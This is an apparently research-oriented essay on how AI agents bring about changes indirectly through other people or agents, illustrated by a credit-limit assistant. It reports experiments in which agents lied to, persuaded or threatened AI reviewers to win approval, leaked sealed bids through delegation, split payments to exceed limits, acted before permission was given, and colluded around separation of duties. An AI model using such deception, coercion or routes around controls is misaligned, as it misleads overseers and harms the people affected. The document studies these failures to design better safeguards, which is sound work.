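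The measured effect of the lie also depends on the comparison. The lie adds 68 points compared with silence, but only 40 compared with the accurate summary the assistant could have sent instead. The 40 points are a better estimate of what the dishonesty contributed, since an honest assistant would also have had some influence.

Once the limit has changed, the test of whether it would have changed without the message is even worse at telling an honest assistant from a lying one. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases like this one, the administrator would raise the limit 2 times with no message, 30 times after an accurate summary and 70 times after a false claim. If no message ever puts her off a raise she would have made anyway, the accurate summary was necessary for 28 of the 30 raises, or 93 per cent, and the false claim for 68 of the 70, or 97 per cent.

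The test can also clear an agent that plainly caused the change. Suppose the assistant files a ticket and instructs the deployment agent at the same time, and either request would have been enough. If the company imagines away only one of them, the limit still changes, so neither request counts as a cause. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) gives a similar example, in which someone shoots a man who is already about to die of poison. The shot is not a "but-for" cause, meaning one without which the death would not have happened, but "the shot or the poison" is. The company can solve its own case by imagining away everything the assistant sent, but that won't help if a sales representative had independently told the administrator the same lie.

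### Causal diagrams and influence through beliefs

The accurate summary and the lie differ in how they work on the administrator, which a single probability can't show. A causal diagram can at least separate the routes by which a message takes effect. In the diagrams that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. If the company scores the assistant on resolved requests, part of its diagram is

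message → administrator's beliefs → credit limit → assistant's score.

An agent can have an incentive to control something only if its action can affect that thing and that thing can in turn affect its score. The administrator's beliefs meet this condition. Training that rewards resolved requests may therefore teach the assistant to influence her beliefs, even if nobody intended it to.

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state we want it in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are their example. They don't try to write a better reward for delicate things, and instead remove the agent's incentive to control them. The designers first choose a default action, such as sending nothing. They estimate what state the delicate part of the world would have been in after the default. Then they score every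 possible action as though the delicate part were in that state, whatever the action really does to it. If a is the action, ā the default, Z the delicate part and U the score, the agent maximises

U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a).

This is a *path-specific objective* because it includes effects that reach the score by some paths and leaves out those that pass through Z.

Their simplest test is a small simulated world in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes the person in and collects 10 points. With the path-specific objective, the agent takes the long route, because the short route's score is calculated as if the person were still there and comes to nothing. If the person falls in for some other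 reason, the agent takes the short route. A credit assistant trained like this would have no incentive to give the administrator a false belief, but it might still exploit one that came from somebody else.

Suppose the assistant's email also includes a completed change form, which saves the administrator ten minutes. If she had the form but believed only what she would have believed without the email, the chance of a raise would be 5 per cent (another invented figure). That is 3 points above the original 2 per cent, and those 3 points are the effect that doesn't go through her beliefs. The accurate summary adds another 25 points through her beliefs, and the lie adds another 65. Under the path-specific objective, the assistant gets the same 3 points for either email, so it gains nothing by lying.

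The assistant also gains nothing by making a good case, since honest arguments work through beliefs too. The company could make the objective less drastic by using the accurate summary as the default. It would then score both emails as though the administrator believed what the accurate summary would have led her to believe, so each would get a 30 per cent chance. Lying still wouldn't raise the score, and the assistant would still have a reason to include a useful form. But because both emails would score the same, the assistant would have no reason to prefer the truth, and the company would need a separate rule against false statements.

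Such a calculation seems to need a causal model of people, which nobody has. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide the real world into the boxes of a diagram and that beliefs are hard to observe. Without further assumptions, experiments can replace such a model only for a single step. For example, the company could send the form on its own and count the raises. But if the administrator replies on Tuesday to an email she read on Monday, her reply affects both what she comes to believe and what the assistant can do next, and no experiment cleanly separates the two paths.

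They reply that the model doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive, because the assumed beliefs need only be independent of what the assistant does. Designers can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, apply a rule for how beliefs usually develop, or keep the beliefs as they were at the start. This is a good answer for someone training an assistant, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to find out whether customer 4471's limit rose because of a false belief. The auditor needs to know what the administrator actually believed.

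The total effect is easier to measure because it requires no model of beliefs. The company could take 200 similar cases and withhold the assistant's message in a random half. With the invented rates, it would see about 2 raises without the message and about 30 with an accurate one. The difference gives the average effect of that kind of message, though individual administrators may differ, with one agreeing to everything and another to nothing.

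Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues trained simulated recommendation systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. Yet preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. The method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. An administrator may not be stable in this sense. After a hundred sound requests, she may stop opening the accounts, even though the assistant had no incentive to make her careless.

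Knowing which changes the assistant intended would help the company decide whether to retrain it, but is less useful for deciding which changes to count, because a customer's limit can be wrong whether the assistant intended the raise or caused it by accident. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention by the outcomes that gave the agent its reason for choosing a course of action. It corrects an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent could "intend" an outcome it had no power to influence.

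### Direct and indirect agency in logic

Logicians can describe action through others without using probabilities. They write E_iφ for "agent i brings it about that φ", where φ describes a state of affairs. The formula implies that φ is true, so it covers only successful actions. In *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, Sergot (2008) uses operators of this kind for unintended and even accidental consequences, and allows the agent to be a simple computational device. The ticket script can therefore be an agent in such a logic without intentions.

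In *Indirect Action, Influence and Responsibility*, Santos and Carmo (1996) added an operator for indirect action. They wanted to describe responsibilities in organisations, where the person responsible for getting something done often gets someone else to do it. Santos, Jones and Carmo (1997), in *Action concepts for describing organised interaction*, combined the distinction between direct and indirect action with another between successful actions and mere attempts. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, list the main principles, with E for direct action and G_iφ for "i ensures that φ", whether directly or through others:

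1. E_iE_jφ → ¬E_iφ. If i gets j to do something, i does not do it directly.
2. E_iφ → G_iφ. Whoever does something directly also ensures it.
3. G_iE_jφ → G_iG_jφ. If i ensures that j does something directly, i ensures that j ensures it.
4. G_iG_jφ → G_iφ. If i ensures that j ensures something, i ensures it.

Let a be the assistant, h the administrator, and φ the statement that customer 4471's limit is 50,000. Suppose the assistant brings it about that the administrator sets the limit, written E_aE_hφ. Principle 1 gives ¬E_aφ, so the assistant did not set the limit. Principle 2 gives G_aE_hφ, from which principle 3 gives G_aG_hφ and principle 4 gives G_aφ, so the assistant ensured that the limit changed. The company's write restriction guarantees ¬E_aφ, but its broad effect specification requires ¬G_aφ. As with the take-grant graph, the restriction can hold while the specification is violated.

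All of this assumes that the assistant brought about the administrator's act, and logicians disagree about whether that is possible. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, accept the principle, which the logician Brian Chellas took from the law, that whoever acts through another acts himself. They point out that Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff cannot accept it. On Belnap and Perloff's account, an agent sees to something only if the agent's earlier choice guarantees it, and any combination of choices by different agents is possible. An administrator who is free to refuse could do so no matter what the assistant sends, so the assistant can't guarantee her choice. Carmo (2007), in *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency*, regards this as a drawback because it rules out at least some ways one agent controls another.

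Neither view fits an administrator who agrees 30 times in 100. The assistant makes raises much more common without guaranteeing any particular one. The ticket script involves no choice, so the assistant's ticket guarantees the change if nothing else interferes.

These logics can also place duties on the wrong party. In standard treatments of obligation, anything that follows from an obligation is also obligatory. If a manager obliges the assistant to get the administrator to raise the limit, it follows that the administrator is obliged to raise it, although nobody has asked her. Carmo calls this result unacceptable and avoids it by dropping the rule. A company that delegates work to AI agents needs to drop it too, or telling the assistant to get someone to act will also oblige that person to act.

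*A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) distinguishes assisting someone from causing them to act. One agent assists another when the other is trying to achieve φ and the first makes sure the attempt succeeds. If the administrator has decided to raise the limit but the form rejects her entry because a field is missing, the assistant assists her by supplying it. The assistant contributed to a change that might not have happened without it, but the decision was hers. The counterfactual test alone might not distinguish this help from persuasion.

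For automated intermediaries, the wholesale company can avoid having to work out what caused a change by adopting what Governatori and Rotolo call a *counts-as* rule, by which an institution treats one act as another. At an auction, for example, raising a hand counts as making a bid. The company could rule that any change the script makes in response to a ticket counts as a change by whoever filed the ticket. For this to work, the database entry must include the ticket number.

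### Free acts and innocent agents in the law

Courts have long had to decide when one person is responsible for what another did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that a central question is whether assigning responsibility requires a different idea of cause from the one we use for prediction. The probability difference is a predictive idea. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré drew an alternative from common sense that gives abnormal events and voluntary human choices priority as causes. Under it, a free, deliberate and informed act by another person usually breaks the causal chain. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds good support in experimental psychology for both principles, abnormality and voluntary choice.

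If the administrator compares accurate accounts with the credit policy and approves the raise, the change counts as hers, because her free and informed act breaks the causal chain from the assistant. If she approves it because the assistant invented the finance director's consent, she is not informed, so the causal chain runs back to the assistant. The probability difference after the event could not separate these cases, because it was 93 per cent in one and 97 per cent in the other.

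Two English cases, summarised by the law revision site PastPaperHero, show how much depends on whether a choice was free. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the victim injected himself with heroin that the defendant had prepared, and the House of Lords held that his voluntary choice broke the causal link. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a victim with catastrophic injuries chose euthanasia, but this did not automatically relieve the person who had caused the injuries of responsibility. Duty can also make an act less free. Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* gives the example of *Pagett*, in which a man used a girl as a shield and a police officer, acting to enforce the law, shot her dead. When the assistant fakes the finance director's approval, an administrator whose job requires her to carry out anything the director approves is in a milder version of the officer's position.

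In English law, someone who intentionally encourages a crime can be guilty as an accessory even if the person who commits it acts freely and so breaks the chain of causation. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that very little encouragement is needed. According to one judgment, a man gives enough encouragement if he answers "oh goody" when someone tells him that they intend to kill his wife. The law thus has a separate category for influence that leaves the other person free to choose. The company could similarly record what the assistant recommended without attributing each resulting change to it.

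The law attributes an act most fully to someone else when the person who carried it out was an *innocent agent*, who didn't know what they were taking part in. In *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, although his wife had handed over the apple. Krook applies this doctrine to AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms. A bank robber's AI agent might pay one person to rent a van, another to drive it somewhere and a third to teach the robber to pick locks. Each task can look harmless, so the people hired may be innocent agents.

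The doctrine shifts responsibility for a crime from the people who carried it out to whoever planned it, but when the planner is an AI agent, there may be nobody to hold responsible. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to found the company and run the meetings. The agent has no legal personality, the user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the hired people may not have known about it. Krook proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable (liable without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge, and making developers liable for public harm and systemic risks.

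Krook describes an existing website, RentAHuman, where AI agents can post jobs for people. One agent asked for somebody to meet its user outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Krook also reports that the site's operation is opaque and that some users call it a scam. The site is evidence that agents can advertise for people to carry out tasks, but not that anyone has committed a crime this way.

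The company can apply only the causal part of this doctrine. It can then count a deceived administrator's raise as the assistant's change without deciding whether the assistant has a guilty mind.

### Counting only influence that bypasses judgement

Hart and Honoré's principle suggests a narrower effect specification, which counts a change against the assistant only if the assistant's influence bypassed the intermediary's judgement. The assistant would no longer be in breach when the customer learned the credit policy and then persuaded the administrator. An accurate summary that the administrator checked would not count either, even with an effect of 85 points. A lie to a suspicious administrator would count if it worked, although its effect was only 13 points. Every change made by a script that checks only whether the fields are complete would also count, because the script exercises no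 judgement.

To apply the specification, the company needs some way to tell when judgement was at work. It could vary the merits of the request instead of the message. Suppose that after accurate summaries administrators raise the limit for 30 per cent of customers who qualify under the credit policy and for 1 per cent of those who don't. Their decisions then follow the merits. Suppose that after a false claim of approval the figures are 70 and 66 per cent. Whether the customer qualifies now makes almost no difference, so the claim is doing nearly all the work. (These figures are invented too.)

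This test has an advantage over asking whether the administrator thought carefully. If the assistant sends forged accounts, she may study them for an hour and apply the policy perfectly. She has used her judgement in the everyday sense, but her decisions no longer depend on whether customers really qualify, and the test would detect that. It would also detect truthful summaries that leave out every late payment, and polite, accurate messages that wear her down by repetition. The company can run the test on the deployment agent without first deciding whether a language model has judgement.

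Dividing a task between people is harder to detect. The assistant could ask one employee to confirm a customer's turnover, another to update the customer's risk class, and a third to run the quarterly recalculation that sets credit limits from both. Each employee may handle their own request correctly without anyone considering whether this customer should have a credit limit of 50,000. A company that tested the employees separately would find nothing wrong. It would have to test the final limit, which requires knowing in advance that the three requests are connected.

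The test also requires an independent answer to who qualifies under the company's credit policy. A formula can provide that answer, but the company has none when the administrator must judge whether an important customer is really about to leave, which is the kind of decision it employs her to make. Some changes, such as deleting an entire database, also happen too rarely to produce a rate.

For a single raise, the company has to rely on weaker signs, such as whether the administrator opened the customer's accounts before approving it. She may have opened them without reading them, or known the customer well enough not to need them. When the signs are unclear, the company needs a default. If it counts the change against the assistant, it will blame the assistant for honest requests that an administrator considered properly but didn't document. If it doesn't, the assistant will escape responsibility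 for a lie whenever the administrator kept no record of why she agreed.

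## Experiments in which one AI agent gets another to act

Smith and colleagues measured percentages like those in the credit-limit example, which did not come from an experiment. They used language models both for the agent that makes a request and for the agent that decides on it. *EAIR* adds experiments in which an agent passes an innocent question to one with more privileges, and protected information still reaches someone who isn't allowed to see it.

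### Getting a reviewer to approve

Smith and colleagues built five simulated workplaces. In three of them, an influencing agent needs approval from another AI agent that acts as reviewer. In the privacy review, the influencing agent proposes a new software feature that has to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. One feature turns employees' activity on a chat platform into scores for performance reviews, and the company has skipped the required impact assessment. In the code review, the influencing agent submits code with a flaw, such as login tokens an attacker could reproduce, and the reviewer can run a security test that exposes the flaw. In the methodology review, it submits a draft paper on impulsivity in dogs. The draft omits an analysis the researchers had committed to in advance but includes a claim that they followed their plan.

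Every request had grounds for refusal in documents that the reviewer could read. The influencing agent couldn't itself record the decision, so any approval it obtained was an indirect change, like a credit limit that the administrator raises at the assistant's request.

In the baseline runs, the researchers told the influencing agent to present the request without arguing for it and to accept the reviewer's decision. In the other runs, they told it to get the request approved by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, it also had tools for applying pressure. In the privacy review, for example, it could file a delay report against the reviewer or report a named employee to the personnel department. Six models played the influencing agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 mini from OpenAI and Gemma 4 31B from Google played the reviewer. The researchers planned 100 runs for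 each combination of models, scenario and instructions in four of the workplaces, and fewer in the fifth.

They report two measures. The first uses every run and compares instructions:

effect of the instruction = P(approval | told to influence) − P(approval | told to accept the decision).

This is Δ from the previous section, except that it varies the agent's instructions instead of a single message. The second measure keeps only the runs in which the agent used the assigned method and broke none of its other instructions. It compares these with baseline runs in which the agent made no attempt at influence. Pooled over the three reviews, approval rose by the following numbers of percentage points:

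| Method | All runs | Only runs that used the method as instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 |

In the baseline runs, reviewers approved about 8 per cent of requests on average, with a range of 2 to 19 per cent depending on the pair of models. The instruction to deceive raised approval of requests that deserved refusal to roughly five times the baseline rate.

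### What the rises measure

The influencing agents had orders to "do whatever it takes" to get approval. The results therefore show what models can do when given that goal, but not how often an assistant would lie to a colleague on its own initiative. The baseline runs provide limited evidence about that. About 3.5 per cent of them contained a false claim, although the instructions limited the agent to documented facts. When the researchers asked afterwards, the agent acknowledged the falsehood in only about a sixth of these runs, so many of the other false claims may have been mistakes.

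Some agents refused their instructions, so the results for all runs also depend on willingness. An automatic grader judged that Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95 per cent of its coercion runs, which largely explains why coercion has a much smaller effect in the first column than in the second. The true rate may be lower, since human annotators confirmed only 43 per cent of the grader's refusal flags in a sample.

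A more serious problem is when the runs stopped. A baseline run ended at the reviewer's first decision, but a treatment run continued after a refusal, which gave the reviewer up to four chances to approve. Suppose a reviewer approves 8 per cent of the time and each decision is independent. The chance of at least one approval in four decisions is

1 − (1 − 0.08)⁴ ≈ 0.28.

That is a rise of 20 points without any influence, which is more than the measured effect of persuasion. Real decisions are unlikely to be independent, because the reviewer can see its earlier refusal in the conversation. As a rough check, the coercion runs allowed the same extra chances but didn't raise approval in the privacy review. Repetition alone therefore probably did little there, unless the threats made the reviewer less willing to approve and cancelled its effect. A baseline in which the agent resubmitted the unchanged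 request after every refusal would have shown how much repetition alone raises approval.

Comparisons between the three methods are safer, since all had the same stopping rule. Agents instructed to deceive gained about 12 points more than agents instructed to persuade. For the wholesale company, the combined effect of influence and repetition may also be the more useful figure, because nothing prevents its assistant from asking the administrator again. Sending every resubmitted request to a second person would remove some of the advantage of asking again.

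The second measure has a different weakness. It selects runs by what the agent did, and the models that used a method as instructed may differ from those that didn't. For deception, a run counted only if the agent made a false claim and later acknowledged it. Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged its false claims 18 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100 per cent, so the more candid models are overrepresented. Smith and colleagues therefore add an estimate that uses all the runs:

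effect of attempting = rise in approval ÷ rise in the share of runs with an attempt.

This gives about 42 points for deception, 20 for persuasion and 10 for coercion. The calculation assumes that the instruction affects approval only through the attempt, which is only partly true because an agent told to threaten may argue its case instead. Allowing for this lowers the estimates to about 36 points for deception and 6 for coercion. The table's figure of 15.0 for coercion is therefore probably too high, while the result for deception holds up well.

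Two features of the design make it hard to judge how good the reviewers were. First, the researchers turned off the reviewers' reasoning, the intermediate text a model can produce before it answers, but left it on for the influencing agents. Reviewers with reasoning might have been harder to influence. Second, every request deserved refusal, so the results don't show whether the reviewers could tell deserving requests from undeserving ones. GPT-5.4 mini approved only 2 to 4 per cent of baseline requests, but a reviewer that refused everything would have done better. The wholesale company would also need to know how many deserving customers GPT-5.4 mini would turn away.

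The researchers asked six practitioners how realistic the privacy review was. The practitioners recognised the pressure on the reviewer, but thought an operations agent was unlikely to knowingly submit a feature that broke the rules. None of their organisations had automated the review itself.

### Lies, arguments and threats

The three sets of instructions produced overlapping behaviour. The persuasion instructions prohibited invented facts, yet 57 per cent of those conversations contained a false claim, and the conversations with false claims accounted for 62 per cent of the approvals. The "persuasion" figure for all runs therefore partly reflects lying. The second measure, which excludes these conversations, still shows a rise of 17.7 points, so persuasion seems to work without demonstrable falsehoods.

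But a conversation without demonstrable falsehoods was not necessarily honest, because the grader counted a claim as false only if the scenario documents contradicted it. In the code review, some agents instructed to deceive made claims about the live system that they had no way of knowing were true, such as which traffic a load balancer lets through. The reviewer then repeated these claims as fact. This may explain why, in the code review, conversations with a counted falsehood ended in approval only slightly more often than those without one (48 against 44 per cent). The gap was larger in the privacy review (48 against 16 per cent), where the documents covered more of what mattered.

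When reviewers refused a request after a threat, they named the coercion in 80 per cent of the refusals and said in 77 per cent that it had no bearing on their assessment. When they approved after a threat, they mentioned it in 71 sentences but never gave it as a reason. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat in the reviews, yet it won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in 98 per cent of its runs. The arguments and false claims that came with the threats were probably the main reason reviewers approved. Smith and colleagues also consider another explanation, that an argument lets the reviewer give in to a threat without appearing to. The reviewer's own account of its decision can't rule this out.

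### Agents with equal standing

In the other two workplaces, neither agent has authority over the other. In one, two assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. Each can place a hold on a time slot, and the meeting is booked only when the holds match. The slot that suits one user best always clashes with something in the other's calendar, but exactly one slot is acceptable to both. The influencing agent scores 1 for its user's preferred slot, 0.5 for another acceptable one, and 0 for a clash or no meeting.

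| Instructions to the influencing agent | Preferred slot | No meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 3% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36% | 35% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 70% | 13% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 54% | 45% | 0.54 |

The influencing agent got its preferred slot far more often through persuasion than through fair negotiation, but persuasion also led to many failed negotiations, so the average score didn't improve. When Sonnet 4.6 was the target, it usually offered the compromise slot, and the influencing agent often held out for more until time ran out. The coercion row isn't comparable with the others because the coercion runs were shorter and the agent wasn't allowed to concede.

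As the target, Sonnet 4.6 accepted the influencing agent's preferred slot in 1 per cent of persuasion runs but 53 per cent of deception runs. It can see only its own user's calendar, so it can't check the influencing agent's claims about the other user's calendar.

The last workplace contains two research agents that work on the same problem and post findings to a shared forum. The influencing agent has a hidden goal of drawing its peer away from the peer's assigned research direction. It can use only its forum posts, and it is not allowed to fabricate results. The share of runs in which the peer changed direction rose by 21 percentage points overall, and by more than 62 when Sonnet 4.6 played both roles. About half of the 23 model pairs showed a clear effect.

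This is better evidence for persuasion than the reviews provide, because fabrication was rare and no early decision could end a baseline run. But a language model judged how much the peer had changed direction. The peer also was not told to resist good ideas from a colleague, so changing direction may have been a sensible response to accurate but selective posts.

### A question passed to an agent with more access

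In *EAIR*'s delegation experiment, an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question, such as one about a project's third-quarter budget. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist can open the full record, although the employee is allowed to see only the public fields. The employee never asks for private data, and nobody in the experiment tries to influence anyone else.

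Restricted information nevertheless reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs, or 78 per cent. In one run, the finance specialist's reply included a vendor's sealed bid of about $2.4 million, and the assistant passed it on. Each of the ten models had nine runs, and the number of runs in which a model disclosed something ranged from one to nine. The specialists disclosed restricted fields in 73 runs, and the assistants stopped only three of those disclosures.

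The 78 per cent figure depends on a language-model judge that counts paraphrases as well as exact matches. A search for exact markers that the researchers had planted in the restricted fields found only 32 disclosures. But a separate search for typical phrases agreed with the judge in 84 of the 90 runs, which suggests that the exact search missed real disclosures.

The setup can present the assistant to the specialist as an untrusted client instead of a trusted colleague, but none of the 90 runs did this, so the experiment can't show how much trust contributed. The channel for asking about the requester was also open in every run, so the experiment can't show what difference it made.

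Making the channel available achieved very little in these runs. The few specialists that used it had already opened the restricted record, and they asked business questions, such as which fiscal year applied. The reply also identified the employee and the fields that person could see, but no specialist used this information to withhold anything. Failing to ask was therefore only part of the weakness. The tool's description may have contributed, since it mentioned only sending a question to the other agent and not that the reply would cover permissions.

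*EAIR* reports 20 new runs in which the software attached the employee's identity and permitted fields to each handoff. No restricted field got through in these runs, which all used a single model that wasn't among the original ten.

These runs tested only disclosure, so they don't measure how often one agent can get another to change data. An agent might be less likely to change a sealed bid than to disclose it.

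These results also provide little evidence of how inclined an agent is to get around its restrictions. The assistant was not told to get around them, which makes the experiment closer to ordinary office work than the approval experiments are, but it could answer only by delegating. Reid and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, in which an agent launches a second agent to do what the first is not permitted to do. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to give an agent a task it can complete within its own permissions, make an agent with more permissions available, and count how often the first agent uses it anyway. Kanchi applies the same principle to agents on shared infrastructure, where the task never requires an agent to touch a peer's resources.

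### Payments, official reports and approvals that nobody gave

Another *EAIR* experiment does involve writes. A language model plays a customer who contacts five service agents in turn and asks each for compensation, without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent may pay up to 20 dollars on its own authority. Company policy limits the total to 40 dollars per customer per quarter, but no software enforces that limit. In 47 of 60 runs, the combined payments exceeded the 40-dollar limit, although each payment was within the agent's authority.

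The customer can't write to the payment ledger, so every payment is an indirect change. Checking each service agent separately would find nothing wrong, as with the employees who each handle one part of a credit-limit change. In about two-thirds of the runs that went over the limit, the agent whose payment crossed it already had the earlier total in its context. Only one such agent mentioned the limit.

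The researchers built in strong reasons to pay. Compensation above a threshold raised the simulated customer's satisfaction score, while checking the payment history used up most of the time allowed. Agents also had to search for the handbook that contained the limit. The 78 per cent rate (the same as in the delegation experiment by coincidence) therefore applies to a workplace that rewards payment and makes checking time-consuming. Under stronger performance pressure, the average total rose from 63 to 72 dollars.

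A third experiment shows how the sender's status affects checking. A reporting agent blamed an outside vendor for a service outage that an internal software change had caused. A reviewer agent could consult the logs before issuing the official assessment. The false claim was worded identically in all 480 runs, but the reporter's position varied. When the reporter was an intern, 1.7 per cent of the reviewers blamed the vendor, compared with 20 per cent when the reporter was a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating.

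Reviewers opened at least one record in 117 of 120 runs with the intern, but in only 94 of 120 with the vice-president. Across all runs, 42 reviewers opened no records, and 37 of them blamed the vendor. Of the 438 that opened at least one, two blamed the vendor. The researchers also recorded each reviewer's private assessment, and with the vice-president only two reviewers published something that contradicted it. The vice-president's position mattered because fewer reviewers checked the claim, and hardly ever because a reviewer found the truth and then concealed it.

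A follow-up tried to separate the effect of the vice-president's title from that of the reporter's power over the reviewer. Errors rose by 25 points when the reporter had that power, but the title alone didn't increase them. This result is only suggestive, since it comes from 48 runs with three models, two of which the researchers chose because they had been easy to influence before.

False approvals can also arise without anyone lying. In a fourth experiment, a finance manager expresses tentative personal support for an 18 per cent discount that the pricing committee hasn't seen. Six agents then turn the discussion into summaries, customer records, forecasts and an email to the customer. In 38 of 150 runs, the email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The first summary nearly always left out how tentative the manager had been. In 50 runs,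 the agent that combined two records found that they gave conflicting statuses for the discount. It chose the more definite version 41 times and never pointed out the conflict.

The wholesale company's assistant could pass on a false approval in the same way. Suppose the finance director remarks that a higher limit for customer 4471 sounds reasonable, another agent records this as "finance director: approved", and the assistant repeats the record to the administrator. The assistant hasn't lied, but her decision now depends on an approval that nobody gave. A specification that counts only the assistant's lies would miss this, but a test of whether her decisions follow the merits could detect it.

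### Why a model acts on another agent's request

These experiments suggest several explanations, but none of the experiments isolates a single one. The first is the way the software delivers messages. Smith and colleagues sent the influencing agent's messages to the target in the format normally used for a user's messages. Developers train models to help users, so a model may treat a request from another agent as one it should fulfil. To test this, researchers would need to send the same request with the sender presented as a user, a trusted agent or an unknown agent. The trust setting in *EAIR* would allow part of that comparison.

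The delegation experiment suggests a second explanation, that models judge how sensitive the information is instead of whether the requester may have it. In 30 runs, the human resources specialists never disclosed anyone's pay but disclosed performance ratings in 21, although the employee had no right to either. The specialists seem to have protected pay because it is a familiar example of confidential information, without applying the employee's permissions to the rest of the record. The handoff made this mistake easy because it included the question but not the employee's permissions, so the specialist had information only about its own access. Its instructions also told it to give a complete answer.

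Checking also takes time. In the outage experiment, a restricted record took 20 minutes to open and the reviewer had 30 minutes to close the case. A model that accepts a claim under those conditions may be responding to the deadline as much as to the sender. In another *EAIR* experiment, a coordinating agent chose who should review a contract, based partly on the candidates' own claims about their ability. With a tight deadline, it usually passed over the only reviewer with access to the company's policies. Without the deadline, it passed over that reviewer less often, by 57 percentage points.

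In the approval experiments, models were much better at recognising pressure than at recognising a false claim. A reviewer can see a threat in the message itself and set it aside without knowing anything else. But a claim that the finance director has approved a new limit looks the same whether it is true or false, and the deployment agent can check it only against a source that the assistant doesn't control. If the wholesale company tested its deployment agent with threats, the agent might well refuse every one and still run the data correction the first time the assistant invented an approval.

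## Experiments on tickets and shared work queues

In the approval experiments, one agent had to persuade another. Much of a ticket queue runs on fixed rules, so an agent that enters the right category or priority can change what happens next without persuading anyone.

### From request to change

NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021) sets out a nine-step process for changing a computer system's configuration. Someone requests the change and records the request. When staff sort incoming tickets (triage), they decide, among other things, whether this type of change needs approval. If it does, specialists analyse and test its effect on security, and a board approves or rejects it. If the change is approved or needs no approval, authorised staff make it, and someone verifies that they made it correctly before closing the ticket.

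| Stage | What it checks | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Whether the ticket is complete and the sender may file it | Reject incomplete tickets and unauthorised senders |
| Triage | What type of change it is and whether it needs approval | Classify the ticket and send it to a team |
| Approval | Whether the change should happen | Notify the approvers and block the change until they decide |
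| Execution | Whether this person or program may make the change | Make the change |
| Verification | Whether the result matches the approved change | Scan the system and compare |

Approval is the only stage at which anyone considers whether the change is justified. Suppose a ticket overstates customer 4471's turnover, and the administrator relies on that figure to approve a limit of 50,000. Verification still passes, because it only compares the new limit with the approved one, and both are 50,000.

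Many tickets go through without approval. NIST's guide lets organisations approve whole types of change in advance or exempt them, and it lists database content updates as typically exempt. A credit limit is database content, so the wholesale company could follow the guide and still let a script apply every complete ticket.

A related control in NIST's security catalogue, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, provides for software that blocks a change until it is approved and software that carries changes out. AI agents can now do some of the reading as well. According to the security company AppOmni, ServiceNow, which sells a ticketing platform, supplies one agent that reads and categorises incident tickets and another that creates and updates records. This doesn't show how many companies use these agents, or how many let them work unsupervised.

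*AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a product for managing agents that checks whether a sender may create a piece of work. On one protected route, it also checks who is calling, whether the task covers the requested tool, and whether the caller still holds the task. These checks cover only who is acting and on which task, so an authorised sender who gives a false reason passes them.

In one run in *The Agent Knew* (2026), an agent reported that it had obtained permission through a ticket to stop a computing cluster, but the permission came only after it had acted. Permission can also lapse before the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) found that when nothing signalled a change in their authority, all the models it tested usually finished the job by taking an action they were no longer authorised to take. Software at the execution stage therefore has to check that an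 approval exists, came before the action, and still applies.

### What separation of duties assumes

*Separation of duties* is the rule that no one may both request and approve the same sensitive change. SPARTA's *CM-3(4)*, which gives guidance for space systems, has the example of an engineer who proposes a patch to flight software and a second official who must sign off on its security impact. *ContextNest* (2026) states the rule formally for documents that AI agents may use. If α(v) is the author of version v, then whoever publishes v must satisfy

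principal ≠ α(v).

Software can enforce this rule by comparing two account names. The rule comes from business practice, where it works because of several facts about employees that may not hold for AI agents.

Unlike an employee, an agent that can start other agents may be able to create its own approver. Agents can also in effect approve their own requests "by routing through each other", according to an industry analysis quoted in Jing (2026), *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets up a situation that would allow this. Three agents compete for one processor, and an agent that finishes a stage of its job may move another agent, but never itself, to the front of the queue. Two agents that took turns promoting each other would shut out the third without breaking the rule.

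NIST's wording allows for this weakness. Separation of duties helps to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", according to the text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. A stricter control, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, requires two qualified people who are accountable for the change. NIST also suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder, but rotation does little if every agent on the rota runs on the same model.

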